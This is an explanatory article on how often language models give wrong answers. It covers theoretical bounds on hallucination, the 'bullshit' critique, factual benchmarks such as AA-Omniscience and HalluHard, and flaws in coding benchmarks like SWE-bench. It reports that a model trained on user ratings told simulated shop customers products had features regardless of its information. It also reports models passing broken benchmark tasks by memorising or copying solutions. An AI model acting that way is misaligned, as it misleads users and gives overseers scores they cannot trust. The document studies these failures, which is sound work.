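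By 2022, Lin and colleagues had added results for newer models, some of which had learned from human preferences or could search the web. These models did better, and the largest versions were again more truthful, although the best still scored far below the person. Evans later wrote that GPT-4 and Claude 3 were substantially more truthful than early models and than their own base models. Kalai and colleagues likewise report that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 scores show what imitation alone produced, so they shouldn't be used to describe current assistants.

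These errors were fixable because somebody had already corrected the misconceptions in writing. Every question in TruthfulQA comes with a source for the true answer, often a Wikipedia page. If Evans's account is right, post-training only had to give the corrections more weight. It couldn't do this for an error that nearly everyone still shares, because few corrections would exist.

### Facts that follow no pattern

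The argument also fails when the texts share no pattern from which a model could infer a fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* separates systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, from arbitrary ones, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to new ones. No rule determines what someone ate, so a model whose training data doesn't mention the lunch can only guess.

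Kalai and colleagues connect such guesses to a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $V$ are valid and $E$ are errors. (Kalai and colleagues write $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ for these numbers.) Now set a quiz in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. Use the language model as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/E$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

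$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items that it misjudges. The last term, $\delta$, measures the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the training text. The usual training of base models tends to make this difference small, for reasons related to calibration.

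The bound follows from the two ways in which the judge can be wrong:

- It can accept an error. It does so only if the model gives that error a probability above $1/E$, so the accepted errors take up at least as much of the model's output as of the error half of the quiz.
- It can reject valid statements. If $\delta$ is small, the model must give the rejected statements as a group about the same probability as the training text does. But each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most $1/E$, so together they can absorb no more than $V/E$. The rest goes to errors.

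Adding the two gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half the quiz. If a model misjudges 10% of the items and the other terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. A model with no information about a set of birthdays would misjudge half the quiz, and nearly every birthday it generated would be wrong.

To turn this into a forecast, we need to know how much of the relevant text concerns facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing's method estimates this from the training text alone. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. If many people in a large sample of birthday notices appear only once, there are probably many others who don't appear.

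Suppose a training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further birthday statements would then be about people missing from the training text. A calibrated base model generates birthdays for such people about as often as the text would, but each guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. We should expect about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements to be wrong.

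Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c E_c} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $E_c$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 in this case. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if the model is well calibrated. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, it falls to about 8%, because the estimate is less certain. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

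The number of facts a model saw only once matters because it indicates how many facts the model never saw. This doesn't imply that the model gets the once-seen facts wrong, and it may well have memorised all of them.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The correct answers are random and independent of one another, so nothing else in the text helps to predict them.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
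- The training text contains no errors, and the questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text.
- The model is calibrated in the sense that $\delta$ is small.

Real text breaks the second and third assumptions, but Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates. Failure of the first assumption is a greater threat to the bound, because a model that can infer some missing facts from related ones will make fewer errors than the singleton rate predicts. The earlier proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allowed for some structure but still had to assume that no unseen fact was much more probable than the average one.

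The bound doesn't cover every invented fact either. Most published articles appear in several places, such as citation lists and their authors' web pages, so *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models may invent them because they have too little capacity to store all the real ones. The paper also finds no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong.

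Developers can deliberately give up the assumption of calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would predict text badly, since people rarely write like that. Their bound therefore makes errors inevitable for well-fitted base models but not for assistants, which can learn to decline. Many tests discourage declining by giving a guess a better expected score than "I don't know".

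### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers argue that chatbots produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech made with indifference to whether it is true. A bullshitter doesn't need to keep track of the truth, unlike a liar, who has to know it in order to hide it. Developers build language models to produce text that looks like human writing, and the same process yields both true and false sentences. On this view, "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it.

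"Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, so that charge is harder to apply to a program that may have no intentions. The argument about outputs needs only the soft version.

The soft version is largely right as a description of how base models learn. The prediction objective does not distinguish a true sentence from an equally likely false one. As a result, when a false rule was as frequent and as regular as the true one, Krestnikov's models generally gave both about the same probability.

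A system that is indifferent to truth can still produce outputs that correlate with it. A photocopier is indifferent to what it copies, but its copy of an accurate encyclopedia is accurate. Someone who calls chatbots bullshitters can accept that likely text is true more often than chance, because that claim is about the text, not the system's attitude. The indifference matters when the training text is wrong or doesn't cover the topic. A careful human author might notice that a widespread claim looks doubtful and check it, but prediction alone wouldn't lead a model to do so.

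One reply to the charge of bullshitting is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it in a blameworthy way. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense, avoid this problem by defining a model's bullshit through its designers' intentions. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a model as having beliefs in a practical sense, so that its indifference to truth can be measured.

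Their Bullshit Index compares two things for each statement. The first is the model's internal belief $p$, the probability it gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. The second is its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third instead, the correlation is 0.14 and the index is 0.86.

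A low index is not evidence of accuracy, because the formula doesn't include the facts. If the first two statements were false and the others true, the model with an index of 0.01 would be wrong about all four. A model that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes also has an index near 0, because its claims still depend closely on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to distinguish such a model from one that asserts what it believes. A model that asserts everything has no index because its claims never vary, which is also why Model A had no phi coefficient. A low index shows that a model's claims depend on what it internally treats as likely, which is useful only if those internal probabilities are related to the facts.

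It is also debatable whether the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer counts as a belief. The probability is another output of the same network, and it might change if the tester worded the question differently.

### What later training does to the argument

Liang and colleagues used the index to study models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is post-training on human ratings. The ratings reflected the immediate satisfaction of users in a simulated shop. The model had to tell a customer whether a product had a certain feature, using information that either confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or didn't mention it.

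The results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, were stark:

| What the model's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model said yes to most customers whatever its information showed. Cramér's V, a measure of association that works like phi for larger tables, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the facts without becoming much more confused about them.

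This is a serious problem for applying the by-product argument to assistants. If people reward pleasing answers, later training can weaken whatever link to the truth a model acquired from text. The experiment is an extreme case, however, because customers could see only the price and a false yes was likely to satisfy them. Other post-training has made models more truthful, as the later results on misconceptions show, so the effect on truthfulness depends on what developers reward.

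When a model is trained on answers that a program has verified, a solution no longer gains probability just because people often write it. In Krestnikov's experiment, training to predict text did not push the model away from the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c. A checker would reject most answers produced by that rule, however many documents had used it. Truth, or at least agreement with the checker, then becomes part of the training objective, so for those problems the argument no longer needs the claim that errors scatter.

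This training works only where a checker exists, and it carries over any mistakes in the checker's answers or gaps in its tests. Evans's account suggests that some of the benefit could spread to other questions, if training strengthens the model's reliance on the kinds of sources and reasoning that lead to correct answers. But the training can't supply arbitrary facts. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, the training can at most teach it to answer "I don't know".

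## Accuracy on factual questions

When asked about a fact it has never seen, a model can only guess or decline to answer, so a test of factual accuracy has to record both how many answers are right and whether the model guesses or declines on the rest. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Jackson and colleagues, records both. Its questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages, so the questions are closer to professional work than to general trivia.

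### Making the questions

A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. When a question had several possible answers, the program made it more specific. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program discarded questions about a publication rather than its subject, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

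Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. One question was which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963 (the answer is Faulkner County). Another was which version of NumPy, a Python library, first let users pass an empty list to one parameter of one function.

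The models have no tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that saying they don't know is better than answering wrongly. Each model gets each question once. Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost the same scores, so a single run seems to be enough for the overall result.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge one possible bias. Because GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, their wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family.

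### Three scores from four grades

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of replies that the grader marks as correct, partly correct, wrong and not attempted. Three scores follow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that declines every question also scores zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 tested at launch.

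The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly explains that the model almost always makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one. The rate doesn't mean that 91% of its answers were false. For example, a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

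Partly correct answers lower the hallucination rate because they count only in the denominator. The rule for grading them is slightly inconsistent. The grading instructions mark down "28.1 million" when the answer key is 28, but accept "100.2 million" when the key is 100 million. This inconsistency probably has little effect on the rankings.

### From the first version to version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company where Jackson and colleagues developed the test, replaced it with version 1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to show differences between models. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grading model.

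The table compares four models from the November 2025 launch with two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of early November 2026. "Definite answers" are answers graded correct or wrong. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, as explained below.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
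| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is 22/32, or about 69%. The published figures are whole numbers, so the exact rate could be from about 65% to 73%.

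For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy as a fraction, the share of wrong answers is $0.11(1-A)$, and

$$0.54 = A - 0.11(1-A), \qquad A = \frac{0.54 + 0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

About 41% of the replies were not correct. Of these, 11% were wrong, or roughly 5% of all replies. In the rest, 37% of all replies, the model declined to answer or answered only in part.

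Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon, but it also gave almost five times as many wrong answers. Of the definite answers each model gave, 93% of Carbon's were correct, compared with 76% of Fable's. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and on whether the user can look up the answers to questions that Carbon leaves open.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further in the same direction, with the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%, so at most 4% of its answers were wrong. But its net score was outside the top three, and therefore no higher than 46. By the same formula, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

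The hallucination rate alone would have ranked the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku far ahead of Fable 5.1, at 26% against 69%. Yet both gave wrong answers to about 22% of their questions. The difference is that Haiku answered only 16% correctly and Fable 68%. (They faced different versions of the test, and Fable's questions were probably harder.)

In the year between the two versions, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 and the best accuracy from 39% to 68%. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the changes to the test can't explain this rise, because removing easy questions should have made it look smaller. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the testers remove 40 that every model gets right, its accuracy falls from 80% to 67% (40 of 60). Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original.

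The first gains came mainly from answering more questions correctly. Days after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached a net score of 13, with accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered around 40% incorrectly, a higher share than Claude 4.1 Opus. Carbon later took the lead by giving very few wrong answers.

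100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal test of difficult questions written by people, shows a similar pattern to Fable's results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without web search the model's answers were 60.1% correct, 12.9% "unsure" and 27% wrong. This would be a hallucination rate of about 68% by the AA-Omniscience formula. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

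### Why hard tests understate everyday accuracy

Test makers choose hard questions because questions that every model answers correctly can't be used to rank the models. As a result, a score on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence of how often a model is wrong when someone asks for the capital of France or the boiling point of ethanol.

Suppose 95% of a person's questions concern well-known facts, which a model gets right 99% of the time, and 5% concern specialist facts, which it gets right 60% of the time. The model would answer 97% of that person's questions correctly, but it would score 60% on a test consisting only of the specialist questions. The 97% figure would describe this person's experience, but the experience of a specialist in patent law might be closer to 60%.

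The lack of search also lowers the scores compared with ordinary use, where many assistants can look things up. Other differences raise them. The questions in AA-Omniscience are unambiguous and need only a short answer, and the instructions encourage the model to abstain rather than guess. Ordinary users ask vague questions, sometimes with a false assumption in them, and often want several paragraphs in reply, which leaves more room for errors.

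Models also get some easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, from another company, scored 92.4%.

This is a much stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. If a model has a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has only a 90.5% chance of being right 100 times in a row ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). A model can therefore score 92.4% while making very few errors on single attempts. The stricter standard matters more to a company that asks a model the same question thousands of times a day than to someone who asks once.

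### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a serious mistake, so graders often score its claims separately. They split the text into statements that can each be true or false, usually with the help of a language model, then look for evidence on each one and decide whether it is correct. The error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number checked.

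If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, its error rate is 10% when measured by claims, but 100% when measured by responses that contain an error. Neither figure reflects how much the mistake matters. In a page of medical advice, a wrong dose and a wrong year of publication each count as one false claim.

OpenAI has used both measures to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. It ran GPT-5.2 Thinking on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the answers. It reported that 0.8% of claims contained errors and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The figures for the older GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%.

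The two rates are consistent under a simple model. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with $n$ claims contains an error with probability $1 - 0.992^n$. This probability reaches 5.8% between seven and eight claims. Real responses often contain more claims, but their errors probably cluster in a few responses, and not every false claim is a major error.

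These rates are much lower than those on hard tests. The company was testing its own product, and it chose the prompts, the grader and the definition of an error. An AI grader can miss an error if the web pages it consults contain the same error.

Measured error rates can vary greatly with the method. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports OpenAI's earlier finding that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The 9.6% figure is far above the later 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, though the two come from different variants of the model as well as different tests. The article states, based on the 9.6% figure, that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. But 9.6% is a share of claims, and the share of responses with at least one false claim would normally be higher.

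Developers' more recent announcements often give only relative improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

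A reduction of 52.5% could mean that the error rate fell from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, a difference that matters to a doctor or a lawyer using the model. The flagged conversations are also far from typical, because an earlier answer in them had already gone wrong. Anthropic likewise describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, without giving an error rate for either model.

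The company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google displays with its search results. Instapundit's *STILL A FEW BUGS LEFT IN THE SYSTEM* quotes a report that 85% of the answers were correct when Gemini 2.5 was Google's best model, and 91% after the update to Gemini 3.

The same report extrapolates the 9% error rate on Oumi's benchmark to all Google searches and arrives at tens of millions of incorrect answers per day. This total is a guess, because it depends on people's searches being as difficult as the benchmark questions. Many searches are for a particular website, and a summary of a well-known topic is probably less likely to be wrong than an answer to a benchmark question.

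### When every claim needs a source

Long answers look much less accurate on HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes its 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions after each one.

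The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported what the model wrote. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of checked claims that failed. This differs from the AA-Omniscience rate, which excludes correct answers from the denominator.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

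Even with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate on HalluHard was almost 50 times the 0.8% that OpenAI reported for the same model. Both results could be correct, because HalluHard selects difficult questions in specialised fields, while most everyday conversations are probably easier. It also requires the cited source to support the claim, so a true claim can fail if the citation is to the wrong paper. The benchmark therefore partly tests faithfulness, and its failure rate is likely to be higher than the share of claims that are false.

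For someone preparing a legal brief, though, the stricter standard is the relevant one, because citing a case that doesn't support their description of the law could get them into trouble even if the description is correct.

Reasoning before answering reduced the error rate overall, but more reasoning did not reliably reduce it further. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

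### Rare facts, domains and languages

The bound based on facts seen only once suggests that models should do worse on rare facts, which may not appear in the training text at all. The low scores of the first models on AA-Omniscience fit this prediction, since it asks about facts that few texts discuss, such as the location of the farm in Loveless v. Diehl. But questions about rare facts also tend to involve obscure terms and exact numbers, which could make them harder too. To separate these effects, a tester would need to know how often each fact appears in the training text, and the developers of most leading models don't publish that text.

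Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that those with more parameters were generally more accurate. A plausible explanation is that larger models can store more facts. HalluHard shows a similar trend within model families. Without search, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5, and 79.5% for Claude Haiku and 60% for Claude Opus.

However, larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 51%, one of the lowest when the benchmark launched, and therefore a better net score than the larger and newer Kimi K2 models. Knowing more facts and declining to guess when the answer is unknown seem to be partly separate abilities.

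The best model also varied by domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These rankings help someone choose a model for legal or medical questions. They don't show whether law is harder for language models than medicine, because the difficulty of each set depends on which questions the test makers kept. A low average in law might only mean that the legal questions were more obscure.

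All the questions in AA-Omniscience are in English, and many of its sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other languages or cultural contexts. A model might answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in Swahili, or it might never have learned a fact about Kenyan law that appears in few texts in any language. Translating the existing questions would test only for the first problem.

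Artificial Analysis also runs a multilingual test in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, with about 400 questions in each. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so comparing a score on this test with an AA-Omniscience accuracy doesn't measure the effect of language.

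### What web search changes

With a search engine, the model no longer has to remember a fact. It has to find a suitable page and report the contents correctly. HalluHard measured the two steps separately for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions:

| Error | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source is wrong or doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

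Search reduced errors of the first kind by 82%, or 32 percentage points, and errors of the second kind by 65%, or 54 points. The second kind therefore fell less only in relative terms, although The Decoder writes that it fell much less. With search, the error rates were still 7.0% and 29.5%, which is the larger problem. If both rates refer to the same claims, then for at least 22.5% of them the model cited a real source that didn't support what it had written.

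A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss all of these errors. That check is less useful when a model uses search, because search removes most of the invented references but leaves many false descriptions of real ones.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages about something else. It could then report those pages faithfully and still give a wrong answer.

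Search also helps only if the model uses it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems with tools, because they can hand the questions they can't answer to a tool. Claude 4.5 Haiku left about 62% of the original questions unanswered or only partly answered. If searching had produced correct answers to all of these, its accuracy would have risen from 16% to 78%. The other 22% would still have been wrong, because the model gave definite answers to them and so would not have searched.

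## Correctness of generated code

To check a claim about a farm in Arkansas, a grader needs a source. To check a program, a grader can simply run it. This makes code one of the easiest kinds of output to grade automatically, but a program that passes its tests can still be wrong. Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers: the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A model might write:

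```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function passes these three tests:

| Input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5] | 5 | 5 |
| [1, 2, 2, 9] | 2 | 2 |

But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. The third test uses a list of even length, but the list's two middle values are equal, so the test can't catch the mistake.

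The function therefore passes its tests but doesn't meet its specification, the description of what it should do. The specification also doesn't cover empty lists, on which the function crashes. A stricter standard is acceptance by a maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a software project. A maintainer might reject even a correct version of this function, because Python's standard library already has a function that does the same thing.

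Most published scores for generated code are based on whether the code passes tests. These scores are too high when the tests miss errors, and too low when the tests check for behavior that isn't in the specification.

### Several attempts at one problem

Some benchmarks let a model try each problem several times. The usual measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, testers generate $n$ programs, count the $c$ programs that pass, and calculate

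$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ programs that contain no passing program. If 3 of 10 programs pass,

$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{7}{10} = 0.30, \qquad \text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.92$$

There are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, and only 21 of them miss all three passing programs. (A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least once in five fresh attempts 83% of the time, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. The formula gives 83% on average over many sets of ten, though a set with exactly three successes gives more.)

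The 0.92 means that at least one of the five programs is probably correct. The tests pick out the correct program afterwards, so the figure doesn't show that the model can identify it. A user who has no tests and chooses one of the five at random still has a 30% chance of getting a working program.

The user could do better by running all ten programs on the same inputs and taking the most common output. As with the dates of the bridge, this works if the errors differ from one another. If the seven wrong programs give seven different outputs, the most common output comes from the three correct programs. But if all seven return the upper of the two middle values, as the function above does, the user will pick that wrong value.

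A high pass@k is therefore useful to someone with a reliable test and enough computing power to generate many programs. For someone who will use the first program they get, the relevant figure is pass@1, which is the same as accuracy.

### The rise of SWE-bench, and its faulty tests

The best-known test of practical programming is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if the patched code passes the tests that failed before the human fix and still passes those that already passed. The model doesn't see these tests.

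In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the best models of early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of this smaller set. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

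Better models explain only part of this rise. The models of 2023 wrote patches in one go, while later ones worked as agents that could look through the project and run code. The 500 problems were also fairer than the original set, and developers didn't all run the same ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's score covered 477 of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489.

The slow progress at the end had another cause, which OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

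- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the issue didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention. One issue described a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix that also dealt with two other issues.
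- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the record was already close to that.

Models could exceed such a limit by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that the model recalled from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of another task and its fix from the task's ID alone. The tests therefore rejected some correct patches and accepted others that the model had partly memorised.

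OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that its public problems come from projects whose licences should discourage developers from training on the code. The best models solved about 23% of these problems at first and 80.3% eight months later. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%). A separate review, with five engineers for each flagged task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

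An earlier audit by an individual programmer, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's counts were higher, but they also included tasks whose tests were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. These tasks made up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without them, OpenAI's counts fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the programmer's upper figure.

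If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed what a strict test required, or passed a weak test with an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

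### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared whether patches pass the tests with whether human reviewers accept them. It asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models as they would any proposed change. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

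The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, instead of 35. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

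The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke something else, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which doesn't make code incorrect. For example, much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus came from patches that now passed the tests but still fell short on code quality. The share of rejected patches is therefore an upper limit on the share that were faulty, as far as the maintainers could tell.

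The models also had only one chance to submit, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but that audit selected problems that a strong model kept failing and counted tests that *could* reject a correct patch. METR counted patches that the tests did wrongly reject, in a small sample from three projects. If most failing patches are wrong, a faulty test will rarely be the only reason for a failure.

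FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed the criteria that a change would have to meet (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it into the project. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

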